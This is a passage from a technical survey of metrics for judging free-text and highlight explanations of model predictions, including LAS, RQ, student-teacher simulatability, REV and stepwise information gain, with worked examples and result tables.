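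Hase and colleagues don't consider it a fault for an explanation to leak the answer, because an explanation can hardly avoid pointing to the answer it explains. Their scorer classifies about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI as leaking.

LAS gives the two groups equal weight so that the larger one doesn't dominate. Suppose there are 90 leaking cases with a mean gain of 0.10 and 10 non-leaking cases with a mean gain of −0.30. The plain average over all 100 cases is (9 − 3)/100 = 0.06, so the explanations seem to help a little. LAS is (0.10 − 0.30)/2 = −0.10, so they seem to do harm. The 10 non-leaking cases determine half the score, so each counts nine times as much as a leaking case. In e-SNLI, where 97% of cases leak, each non-leaking case would count about 32 times as much.

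A scorer that can predict the answer from the explanation alone will nearly always predict it when it also has the input. If it always does, c(x, e) is 1 throughout the leaking group, and LAS₁ equals one minus the scorer's accuracy on that group's inputs alone. The leaking half of the score then depends on how hard the answers are to guess from those inputs, and hardly at all on what else the explanations contain.

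### Scores for models and people

Hase and colleagues compared four ways of generating explanations, all built from T5 models trained on human explanations. "Reasoning" models write an explanation from the input alone, while "rationalising" models also receive the answer they have to explain. In the multi-task versions, one T5 learns both to answer and to explain. In the serial versions, one T5 writes explanations and another reads them before choosing an answer. The serial rationalising model writes an explanation for every possible answer and picks the best answer-explanation pair.

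The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% margins of error, and the scorer's plain accuracy when given both the input and the explanation. For human explanations, the scorer predicts the human's answer instead of a model's.

| Explanations | LAS, e-SNLI | Accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
| Multi-task, reasoning | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |
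| Multi-task, rationalising | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |
| Serial, reasoning | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
| Serial, rationalising | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |

Rationalising models did better than their reasoning counterparts on both datasets, and the serial rationalising model scored about as well as people. Hase and colleagues caution that this means only that the model's explanations and people's explanations had a similar effect on the scorer. They found no correlation between LAS and BLEU.

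The two models' low scores come from different halves of the LAS formula. The multi-task reasoning model's non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the scorer, which pulled its LAS on e-SNLI down to −15.83 even though the scorer predicted the model's answer correctly in almost 94% of all cases. The serial reasoning model's explanations tended to leak the answer when it was already easy to guess, so they could do little to improve the scorer's accuracy.

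When Hase and colleagues repeated the training with two other random seeds, the multi-task reasoning model scored −5.55 and −4.66 on e-SNLI instead of −15.83, though the order of the methods mostly stayed the same. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa-Large as the scorer lowered the score of human explanations on e-SNLI from 4.31 to −1.09, so whether they help on this dataset depends on the scorer. The number of leakage groups mattered less. LAS typically changed by less than one point with 2 to 100 groups based on the scorer's calibrated probabilities.

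### Checking LAS against people

To test whether T5 is a reasonable substitute for a human observer, three of the researchers predicted the model's answers themselves in 600 cases. Each case needed three predictions (from the input, from the explanation and from both), each made by a different researcher. The researchers agreed with T5 on whether the explanation leaked the answer in 468 of the 600 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53. In most of the disagreements, the explanation gave the answer away to a person but not to T5.

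The correlation between T5's gains and the human observers' gains was weaker, at 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the human observer, and of the 85 that misled T5, only 23 misled the human. In most of the other cases the human gain was zero, because people could guess the answer from the input or were not confused by a clumsy sentence. People were better at predicting human answers and T5 was better at predicting models' answers, by about 13 points on average. However, the researchers who acted as observers, unlike T5, had no training phase to learn how the model tends to answer.

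Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate explanations for 200 cases from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5, according to whether they showed why someone had picked the answer. The ratings did not track how much the explanations helped the scorer. Among leaking explanations in CoS-E, the average rating was 2.39 for those that misled the scorer, 2.65 for those that made no difference, and 2.58 for those that helped. Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, although the instructions asked for low ratings when an explanation only repeated the answer.

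This result means that LAS is a poor measure of plausibility, but it doesn't count against LAS as a measure of faithfulness, which people's ratings cannot test. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, nevertheless justify using LAS by saying it correlates highly with human judgement. They applied it to step-by-step reasoning written by the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, again with T5-Base as the scorer. They test faithfulness separately and treat the LAS score as a measure of "utility", which seems a better description of what LAS can establish.

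Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, checked LAS with explanations that were bad by construction. They used a version of e-SNLI in which an image replaces the premise, and withheld parts of the input from the model that writes the explanations:

| What the explanation generator received | LAS |
|---|---|
| Image, hypothesis and label | 0.047 |
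| Hypothesis only | −0.035 |
| Image only | −0.063 |
| Label only | 0.068 |

LAS correctly gave lower scores to explanations based only on the hypothesis or only on the image. But explanations generated from the label alone, without the image or hypothesis, scored highest, likely because templated wording can reveal the label, as Sia and colleagues also suggest. They scored about two points above the complete explanations, a gap smaller than some of the margins of error in the original experiments, so the order may be due to chance. Even so, a good measure of faithfulness should have scored the complete explanations clearly higher. Sia and colleagues prefer to test the explained model itself on changed inputs.

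### Gold labels as the target

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use a simpler score, Rationale Quality (RQ), in which the target y is the gold label:

RQ = accuracy(y | x, e) − accuracy(y | x)

RQ uses two separate T5 models, one trained on inputs with human explanations and one on inputs alone. It does not correct for leakage.

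They wanted to know how a model's answers and explanations change when its input becomes noisy. They used gold labels because, with a lot of noise, the answers degenerated until no scorer could predict them. An automatic score was the only realistic option for more than 250,000 cases. One of the researchers judged 60 cases from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the score 82.5% of the time.

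Scores can differ greatly depending on whether the scorer has to predict the gold label or the model's answer. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its explanations always make its answer clear, whether right or wrong. A scorer that follows these explanations will predict the model's answer every time, but the gold label only 60% of the time. If the scorer predicts the gold label 65% of the time without explanations, RQ is −5 points, because the explanations also lead it to the model's wrong answers.

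Generated explanations had negative RQ scores, while human explanations scored 7.77 points on e-SNLI and 21.26 on CoS-E. Explanations from a T5 model that produces its answer and explanation together scored −0.86 on e-SNLI and −6.21 on CoS-E. Explanations from a model trained to write them from the input without ever seeing a label scored −1.63 and −12.11. The negative scores may be due partly to explanations of wrong answers and otherwise to badly written text, but RQ cannot separate the two.

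Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 model to predict the gold label from human explanations without the question or sentence pair, though for CoS-E it did receive the answer options. Its accuracy was 97.67% on e-SNLI and 84.84% on CoS-E, very close to the shares of leaking explanations that Hase and colleagues estimated (97% and 85%). Adding the sentence pair raised accuracy on e-SNLI by only about one point, so a scorer that has the explanation has little need for the sentence pair.

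### Testing a student without explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) doubt that averaging over two groups solves the leakage problem. If every explanation leaks, LAS₀ has no cases to average, so LAS is undefined. If all but one leak, they argue, the score will be high even though the explanations are trivial.

The LAS score is arbitrary when only one case does not leak. Suppose the scorer guesses 70% of the leaking cases from the input alone and all of them with the explanation, so that LAS₁ is 0.30. The gain on the one nonleaking case can be −1, 0 or 1. LAS is the mean of the two groups' gains, so it would be −0.35, 0.15 or 0.65, and the explanations could look harmful or excellent depending on that one case.

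Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by withholding explanations during the test. They compare this to university applicants who study past admissions decisions together with the committee's reasons, and then have to predict new decisions without any reasons. A remark such as "we received far too many applications" reveals that the committee rejected someone, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next decision.

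In their framework, the explained model is the teacher and the scorer is a student that learns to imitate it. One student trains on inputs and the teacher's answers, and another also gets the teacher's explanations. Both then predict the teacher's answers for new inputs:

value of the explanations = agreement(student trained with them, teacher) − agreement(student trained without them, teacher)

Agreement is the share of new inputs for which the student and the teacher give the same answer. Gold labels play no part.

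Most of the experiments used highlights. The teacher was a BERT classifier of film reviews with 93.5% accuracy, and seven methods each marked the top 10% of tokens in a review. Some students learned from the marks through attention regularisation, which pushes the student's attention weights towards the marked words. Others used multi-task learning, in which the student learns to predict both the teacher's answer and which words are marked.

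As controls, Pruthi and colleagues used random words and a trivial code that marks the first 10% of the review if the teacher's answer is "positive" and the next 10% if it is "negative". A scorer that had this code during the test could read off every answer. These are the results for BERT students trained with attention regularisation:

| Highlights | Agreement after 1,000 reviews | Agreement after 2,000 reviews |
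|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Trivial code | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Teacher's attention weights | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The trivial code clearly hurt the student's performance here, because it drew the student's attention to the opening of the review regardless of the content. Highlights from the teacher's attention weights helped most. This might be expected when the student learns through its own attention, but it also held for BERT students that used multi-task learning.

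However, the protection against trivial explanations did not always hold. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time after multi-task training on 4,000 reviews without highlights. Random words raised this to 75.8%, the trivial code to 77.4% and the teacher's attention weights to 78.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any second task. With 8,000 reviews, the trivial code's advantage over no highlights shrank to 0.6 points, while the attention weights still gave a gain of 3.2 points.

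The choice of student also affects the ranking of methods. The average rank correlation across all pairs of student types and ways of learning was 0.52, though changing only technical settings such as the learning rate left the order almost the same (0.95). The correlation between the student-based rankings and those from sufficiency and comprehensiveness was 0.39. LIME came first on both of those measures but was among the weaker methods when scored with students. Pruthi and colleagues think LIME did well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness because it also uses altered sentences like those in these deletion tests.

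Thirty crowdworkers also took the test. They saw 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's answers for 20 without highlights. Those who had seen randomly highlighted words were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. The differences were not statistically significant, and 40 examples are probably too few for people to learn how a classifier behaves.

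Both tests require training models for each set of explanations. LAS needs one scorer, which can then give each explanation its own gain. The student-teacher test needs several students, because Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over different architectures, amounts of data and learning methods. It gives one value for the whole set, so it cannot identify which explanations are bad. It also needs a way for the student to learn from each explanation format, and Pruthi and colleagues left free-text explanations to future work.

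Withholding explanations doesn't guarantee that the test measures faithfulness either. A student can easily imitate a teacher that is right 93.5% of the time by becoming good at the task. Highlights that mark the words expressing a reviewer's opinion would help the student learn the task, even if the teacher relied on different words.

### Whether human explanations help models

Pruthi and colleagues trained a BERT student on 600 film reviews with gold labels. Attention regularisation with human highlights raised its score from 75.5% to 81.5%. The gain was about three points with 1,200 reviews, so the highlights helped most when data was scarce.

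Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, studied free-text explanations in five datasets. These include ECQA, two versions of CoS-E, and ComVE, in which a model has to say which of two sentences goes against common sense. They trained T5-Base with and without explanations and measured its accuracy on the gold labels:

| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations only in the test | Explanations in training and test |
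|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% |

A model that had never trained with explanations often did worse when it received them. On e-SNLI, T5 lost 23 points, mostly on neutral pairs, while BART's losses were mostly on neutral and contradictory pairs. Yao and colleagues suspect that the many negations in the explanations for these pairs caused the losses. After training with explanations, the same kind of model did better on all five datasets, including CoS-E, whose explanations earlier researchers had criticised as noisy.

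Their own score, TREU, adds the two changes:

TREU = (accuracy with explanations in training and test − accuracy without) + (accuracy with explanations only in the test − accuracy without)

For e-SNLI this is 7.4 − 23.1 = −15.7 points, even though the explanations took a trained model to 98.1%. Reporting the two parts separately seems more informative. Yao and colleagues argue for TREU because it ranked the five datasets in the same order for T5 and BART, whereas the second part alone, which they call the simulatability score, did not. But the two simulatability rankings differ only in the order of the bottom two datasets, which were 1.4 points apart on BART. Their criticism that simulatability ignores training also doesn't apply to LAS or RQ, whose scorers train with explanations.

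The high accuracies in the last column may come from explanations that leak the label, so they don't show that the models learned to reason from explanations. T5 found the gold label in 97.67% of e-SNLI cases from the explanation alone, so leakage could account for almost all of the 98.1% accuracy with both texts. ECQA explanations average about 64 tokens and give reasons for and against every answer option, which makes the right one easy to spot. Models trained with explanations also did worse than ordinary models when the explanations were missing, so they had come to depend on the explanations.

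Training a model to write explanations is less useful. T5 models that had to write an explanation along with the answer scored 64.6% on CoS-E 1.0 and 51.3% on ECQA, about five and six points lower than models that only answered. Hase and colleagues found no statistically significant change in accuracy for any of their four models.

Newer language models can use human explanations without such training. In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) gave explanations as hints to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, after replacing label words such as "contradiction" with a placeholder. On e-SNLI, human explanations raised the accuracy of Llama 3 from 54% to 71% and that of Gemma from 61% to 79%, while a small DeepSeek model stayed at 34%. Explanations written by the DeepSeek model raised the accuracy of all three models to 95% or 96%.

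That does not make them better explanations in the sense of LAS. Zaninello and colleagues gave the gold label to the model that wrote the explanations, so the explanations justify a known answer and don't explain any model's prediction. The placeholder hides the label's name but not its meaning. For example, "Leaning over the truck means that he is touching it" contains no label word, but a capable model will still infer entailment from it.

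## Measuring the gain in log-probability

In LAS and RQ, the gain of a single explanation is −1, 0 or 1, and a 0 can mean that the scorer was right both with and without the explanation or wrong both times. Chen and colleagues applied both measures to 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for the correct answers to CommonsenseQA questions. The gain was 0 for 56% of them under LAS and 60% under RQ. The scorer's probabilities can distinguish between many of the explanations that score 0.

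### Pointwise mutual information

For an input x, an explanation e and a target y, the log-probability gain is

gain = log P(y | x, e) − log P(y | x) = log [P(y | x, e) / P(y | x)]

An explanation that doubles the probability of the target has a gain of log 2, whatever the initial probability. This is about 0.69 nats with natural logarithms, or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms.

In information theory this quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the target and the explanation, given the input. PMI compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

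PMI(y; e | x) = log [P(y, e | x) / (P(y | x) · P(e | x))]

The gain equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the label y and the explanation e given the input x, which is log [P(y, e | x) / (P(y | x) · P(e | x))]. Writing the joint probability P(y, e | x) as P(y | x, e) · P(e | x) cancels P(e | x) and leaves the gain. Writing it as P(e | x, y) · P(y | x) gives log [P(e | x, y) / P(e | x)], so the gain also measures how much more likely the explanation becomes once we know the label. "The answer is bark" is far more likely when the answer is "bark" than otherwise, so it has a high PMI even though it gives no reason for the answer.

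### Log ratio and log-odds

The gain is a ratio of probabilities, but we could also compare odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log [p / (1 − p)], and the two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders:

| Probability without the explanation | Probability with it | Gain (nats) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

The change in log-odds equals the gain plus a term for all the other answers. In the first row, their combined probability falls from 0.60 to 0.20, by a factor of 3, which adds log 3 = 1.10 to the gain. In the second row it falls from 0.10 to 0.01, by a factor of 10, which adds 2.30.

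Statisticians call the change in log-odds the weight of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) proposes it as a basis for explaining predictions, and *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) applies it to scores for the importance of input features. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of y after the evidence = log-odds of y before it + log [P(e | x, y) / P(e | x, not y)]

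With two possible answers, the last term depends only on how much better the evidence fits one answer than the other. Evidence that is six times as likely under the first answer as under the second raises the first answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.80, or from 0.90 to about 0.98. The weight of evidence is 1.79 in both cases, but the gain is 0.69 in the first and 0.09 in the second.

Log-odds are therefore better for judging how strong the evidence is, while the gain is better for judging how much the evidence helped a particular scorer. Log-odds also have two practical drawbacks. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, although the scorer had little doubt left to remove. When the target is free text, "not y" includes other wordings of the same answer.

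### The limit on the gain

A log-probability is never above zero, so the gain cannot exceed the label's surprise without the explanation:

gain ≤ −log P(y | x)

If the scorer gives the label a probability of 0.40 without the explanation, the gain can be at most 0.92. If that probability is 0.90, the gain can be at most 0.11, however good the explanation is. The gain has no lower limit. One generated explanation in Chen and colleagues' paper scores −4.75, which cancels out nine explanations that score 0.5 each.

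If all the probabilities come from one consistent distribution, the symmetry of PMI also means that the gain cannot exceed the surprise of the explanation itself, −log P(e | x). A highly predictable explanation therefore adds almost nothing. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves a version of this limit for averages over reasoning steps. Given the other steps, a step's information about the answer is at most the step's entropy, which is its average surprise.

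### Calibration

These gains depend on the scorer's calibration, which may be poor. Suppose there are two possible answers, the probabilities in the table above are calibrated, and an overconfident scorer doubles their log-odds. With this scorer, the first explanation raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.94, so its gain is 1.12 instead of 0.69. The second raises it from 0.988 to 0.9999, so its gain is 0.01 instead of 0.10.

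The same overconfidence inflates one gain and reduces the other to almost zero, so dividing all scores by a constant would not correct them. The changes in log-odds double, which preserves their order, but real miscalibration is unlikely to be this regular. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) notes that likelihood ratios also misrepresent the evidence when the models behind them are uncalibrated.

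### Information that a given model can use

Mutual information is defined with true probabilities, but researchers only have the probabilities that a scorer assigns. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this dependence on the scorer part of the definition. It gives the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, these messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, although anyone else would learn almost nothing from them.

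Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of models. V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that any model f in the family can reach, with the text X or with no text (∅):

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[∅](y)

V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. V must allow a model to ignore the text, which ensures that V-information is never negative.

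Scores of explanations need such a restriction. A deterministic classifier's answer is a function of its input, so an unlimited observer who knew the classifier could compute the answer from the input alone, and no explanation could add anything. The effect of a stronger scorer is hard to predict. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family never raises V-entropy, with or without the text, but V-information is the difference between the two entropies, so it can rise or fall. A stronger scorer may benefit from an explanation that a weaker one could not use, or it may now predict the answer without it.

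In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues extended the definition to the information that a text adds to a baseline B:

I_V(E → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | E, B)

Both scorers have the baseline, B. Comparing a scorer that has only the explanation, E, with one that has only B would give a different result. "Holding a stick takes hands" is of little use without the two sentences about the adult with the stick, so a scorer with only this explanation would probably do worse than one with only the sentences. The explanation may still help a scorer that has both.

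V-information is an average over a dataset. For single examples, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta defined pointwise V-information (PVI) in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021):

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g and g′ are two trained models from the family. The measure was meant for finding hard examples, which have a low PVI. A single value can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that this means the model would have done better to ignore the input. In practice, averages can also be negative, because trained models are not the best possible and may be given explanations unlike those they were trained on.

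Xu and colleagues also bound the error of estimating V-information from a sample, assuming that log-probabilities stay between −B and B. With B = 5 and 1,000 examples, one of the bound's two terms is already 0.77 nats at 90% confidence. The actual error may be smaller, since this is a worst case, but the bound is too loose to guarantee that differences of a few hundredths of a nat are real.

### REV

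Chen and colleagues' REV score is the pointwise version of conditional V-information and uses a vacuous sentence as the baseline. Computing it takes three steps.

The researchers first build the vacuous sentence b from the input and the label. For questions, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters turns the question and answer into a statement. For sentence pairs, they join the premise and the hypothesis with "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to", and another model paraphrases the result into a sentence such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach".

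Next they train two T5-Large scorers, g and g′, to produce the gold label. The scorer g receives a human explanation together with the vacuous sentence, and g′ receives only the vacuous sentence.

Finally they subtract. For an explanation r of a label y,

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

A dataset's score is the average over its examples.

REV ranks the three explanations of "bark" as a reader would. The crowdworker's full explanation scores 2.11, and "Bark is covering" scores −4.37. The vacuous sentence only repeats the baseline, so its score should be close to 0. The scores are much closer for the question of where to put a car near your house. The database sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scores 0.43, and the crowdworker's explanation scores 0.48. Over 250 answers, the database sentences averaged 0.26 and the human explanations 1.14.

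Chen and colleagues scored human explanations and those of a T5-Large model on four datasets. These include QuaRTz, which has questions with two options about how quantities affect each other, and a general statement that serves as the explanation:

| Dataset | Human explanation of the gold label | Model's explanation of the gold label | Model answers, then explains | Model explains, then answers |
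|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The human explanations in ECQA score higher than the noisy ones in CoS-E, as expected. In CoS-E, even the T5 model's explanations score higher than the human ones. Chen and colleagues also conclude that QuaRTz has the best explanations and that those in e-SNLI are poor because so many follow templates.

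Comparisons of REV between datasets are doubtful because the gain cannot exceed −log g′[b](y), the label's surprisal given the vacuous sentence. If the logarithms are natural, an average of 1.39 on QuaRTz means that g′ typically gave the label a probability of 0.25 or less, even though the vacuous sentence contains it. This is probably because the scorers never receive the question, so g′ has to predict which part of the sentence is the answer. An explanation can remove this uncertainty without giving a reason for the answer. *RORA* (2024) reports a REV score of 0.436 for just restating the question.

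In e-SNLI, by contrast, a word such as "indicates" practically states the label, which probably leaves g′ with little surprise for any explanation to remove. The low scores may be due to this as much as to the templates. One remedy would be to divide the gain by the surprise. Sun similarly divides the information that highlights give about a label by the label's entropy, to get the share of the uncertainty that they explain.

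The vacuous baseline also doesn't suit every task. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) applies REV to reasoning that helps a model rewrite a negative thought as a positive one. The target is the whole rewritten text, and the baseline includes the negative thought instead of a vacuous sentence. The reasoning's average score was positive on all three datasets.

### Wrong answers and human judgement

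REV can be positive for a wrong answer because the gold label does not appear in the formula. Both the vacuous sentence and the target use the answer that the explanation is meant to support. One example asks what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, and the gold label is "get tired". When the researchers altered the model's input, it answered "backache" and described this as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line. That explanation scored 1.33, almost as high as the 1.36 for the explanation of the correct answer, which the model gave with the unaltered input. Chen and colleagues list two limitations: REV can be positive for wrong answers, and it does not check whether an explanation is true.

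A measure of faithfulness should give high scores to explanations that fit a model's answer even when that answer is wrong. But the scorers learn only from gold labels and human explanations, not from the behaviour of the model being explained. A high score therefore means that a text supports an answer the way human explanations support correct answers.

The human study on ECQA tested a related quality. For 230 questions, three crowdworkers judged each of the four kinds of explanation in the table. They gave an explanation −1 if it didn't justify the answer, and otherwise rated how much information it added on a scale from 0 to 3. Human explanations scored highest, followed by the model's explanations of gold labels, those written after an answer, and those written before one.

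REV gave the same order, whereas LAS and RQ scored explanations written before the answer higher than those written after it, and also gave high scores to vacuous sentences. However, agreement on the order of four averages is weak evidence, especially when the last two REV averages differ by only 0.02. The crowdworkers were also rating exactly what REV was designed to measure, and they knew nothing about how the model had reached its answers.

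For 80% of the 250 GPT-3 explanations, REV's sign matched human judgement of whether the explanation supported the label. LAS was positive for only 35% of the explanations and RQ for 23%. But the explanations came from a set chosen for its quality, so a score that was positive for nearly all of them might also have agreed well with human judgement.

In one check, REV appeared to depend moderately on the scorer. Replacing T5-Large with T5-Base, BART-Large or GPT-2 Large changed the scores but not the order of the four kinds of ECQA explanation. T5-Large gave the highest scores.

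### Noise and chains of thought

Chen and colleagues also tested how the scores change when the explained model gets worse. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors that represent its input words. For the model that explains before it answers, REV and RQ fell in similar ways as the noise increased, while LAS changed less. They suspect that the LAS scorer, which trains on the explained model's own outputs, had learned to handle garbled explanations.

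For the model that answers first, REV did not drop until the noise variance reached about 20, although accuracy was already falling. The model had begun to give wrong answers with reasonable-sounding explanations, which REV still scored highly. REV fell only once the explanations themselves deteriorated. RQ, which uses the gold label, mostly reflected the model's wrong answers at high noise.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, led to a similar result. On commonsense questions, GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and had an average REV score of 0.92. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, was right 59% of the time and had an average score of 0.99. For both models, correct and incorrect answers had similar distributions of scores. The reasoning generally supported whatever answer followed, so REV was of little help in telling which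 answers were right.

### Single reasoning steps

A chain of thought may contain both useful and useless steps, which one score for the whole text cannot separate. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, compute a gain for each step, with the model's predicted answer â as the target:

gain of step i = log g[s₁, …, sᵢ](â) − log g′[s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁](â)

One example from Prasad and colleagues is the question of what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. The conclusion of the model's first step is that the Moon and Earth are planets, which is false and doesn't help answer the question. The conclusion of the second is that gravity causes the Moon to orbit Earth. A useless step should have a gain near 0. Prasad and colleagues use the lowest gain of any step as the informativeness of the whole chain, because they consider a chain only as good as its worst step. They use separate measures to test whether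 each step follows from its premises and whether it contradicts anything earlier.

If one scorer supplies all the probabilities, the gains of the steps add up to the gain of the whole chain, but the order of the steps affects how much of the total each one gets. When two facts are useful only together, almost all of the gain goes to the second, and scoring the chain by its minimum gain penalises it for the first. This seems to happen in practice. In Entailment Bank, a dataset of human-written chains, only 72.7% of chains had a positive gain at every step. Adding together the gains of every two consecutive steps raised the share to 87.7%. Of the chains with an inserted repetition, paraphrase or irrelevant sentence, between 35% and 39% had a positive gain at every step.

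Prasad and colleagues used Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect detection, to measure how well the score detects such insertions. With a trained T5-Large as the scorer, Somers' D was 0.67 for irrelevant sentences, compared with 0.54 for the best earlier metric. For word-for-word repetitions it was 0.66, lower than the 0.83 for a metric based on text similarity. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score's correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was only 0.30.

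They also compared scorers with and without training:

| Scorer | Repetition | Paraphrase | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, trained (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 XL, untrained | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA, untrained (7 billion) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Training helped the smaller model, but a larger model did slightly better without training. This matters because training requires good human explanations, which most tasks don't have. GPT-3.5 generated its probability for the answer as a number in text. On a sample of 50 chains, it reached between 0.54 and 0.58, slightly above untrained GPT-2 XL.

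### Large models as untrained scorers

Later work often uses a large pretrained model without further training. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures how much each step of a medical or mathematical solution helps Qwen2.5-7B predict the correct answer. The score is the average drop per step in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token.

This choice changes the results considerably. A drop from 100 to 50 counts as 50 and a drop from 2 to 1 counts as 1, although the log-probability gain per token is 0.69 in both cases. Datasets with improbable answers therefore dominate. The four models in the main comparison scored about 9 on one medical benchmark and between 0.1 and 0.2 on another. The drops also add up to the difference between the first and the last perplexity, so the average is

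(perplexity before the first step − perplexity after the last step) / number of steps

The intermediate perplexities cancel out. If a chain reaches the same final confidence in twice as many steps, its score is half as high. The study found that training on worked examples lowered the score by 38.9% on average, and attributes this partly to redundant steps. The score alone doesn't show whether the reasoning also became less sound.

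The study notes that a step based on a false medical claim can raise the probability the scorer assigns to the correct answer, so it separately checks each step against medical textbooks. On four of the five medical benchmarks, the results of this check correlated more strongly with accuracy than the gain did.

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, found a more basic problem: the log-probability of the true answer showed no consistent difference between correct and incorrect solutions, and was often higher in the incorrect ones. Qwen3-8B, again without further training, scored solutions by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B to nearly 5,000 problems from the MATH dataset. After each step, Guo computed this log-probability and the scorer's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about each token of the answer. The entropy fell steadily in solutions that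 ended correctly and stayed lower than in incorrect ones.

This is surprising, because entropy does not depend on which answer the scorer favours and can also fall when the scorer becomes confident in a wrong answer. The result comes from one scorer and one dataset, and the curves are averages over many solutions. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) reports the opposite for single steps. Steps with a low gain in the log-probability of the correct answer tended to be those that people had marked as wrong. *Think or Not?* (2025) computes both quantities, but its formula for the correct answer subtracts in the reverse order, so a helpful step gets a negative value.

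Most of these measures use the correct answer as the target. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that scoring the generated answer would measure the model's consistency with itself instead of its progress towards the right solution. For explaining a prediction, however, consistency with the model's own answer is more relevant.

*Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) does use the predicted label, in a method for detecting misinformation. It removes one part v of an explanation E and measures the change:

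Δ = log P(ŷ | x, E) − log P(ŷ | x, E without v)

It then averages −log(1 + e^(−Δ)) over the cases that contain this part. This function approaches 0 when Δ is large and positive but falls almost one-for-one with Δ when Δ is negative, so a few very large gains cannot offset the losses from parts that make the label less likely.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures the effect of a reasoning step by the change in the share of sampled continuations that reach the same final answer. This requires many samples for every step, but it doesn't rely on the model's probability for one particular wording of the answer. When a scorer's probabilities are not available, *PromptNCE* (2026) estimates PMI from probabilities that a language model generates as text in response to prompts. It tests these estimates on three datasets for which human data provide the true values.

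## Explanations that give away the label

StrategyQA is a dataset of true-or-false questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. For this question, people supplied the facts that Chuck Norris is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. These facts give a reason for answering "true", but the sentence "The answer is True" helps a scorer far more, even though it gives no reason.

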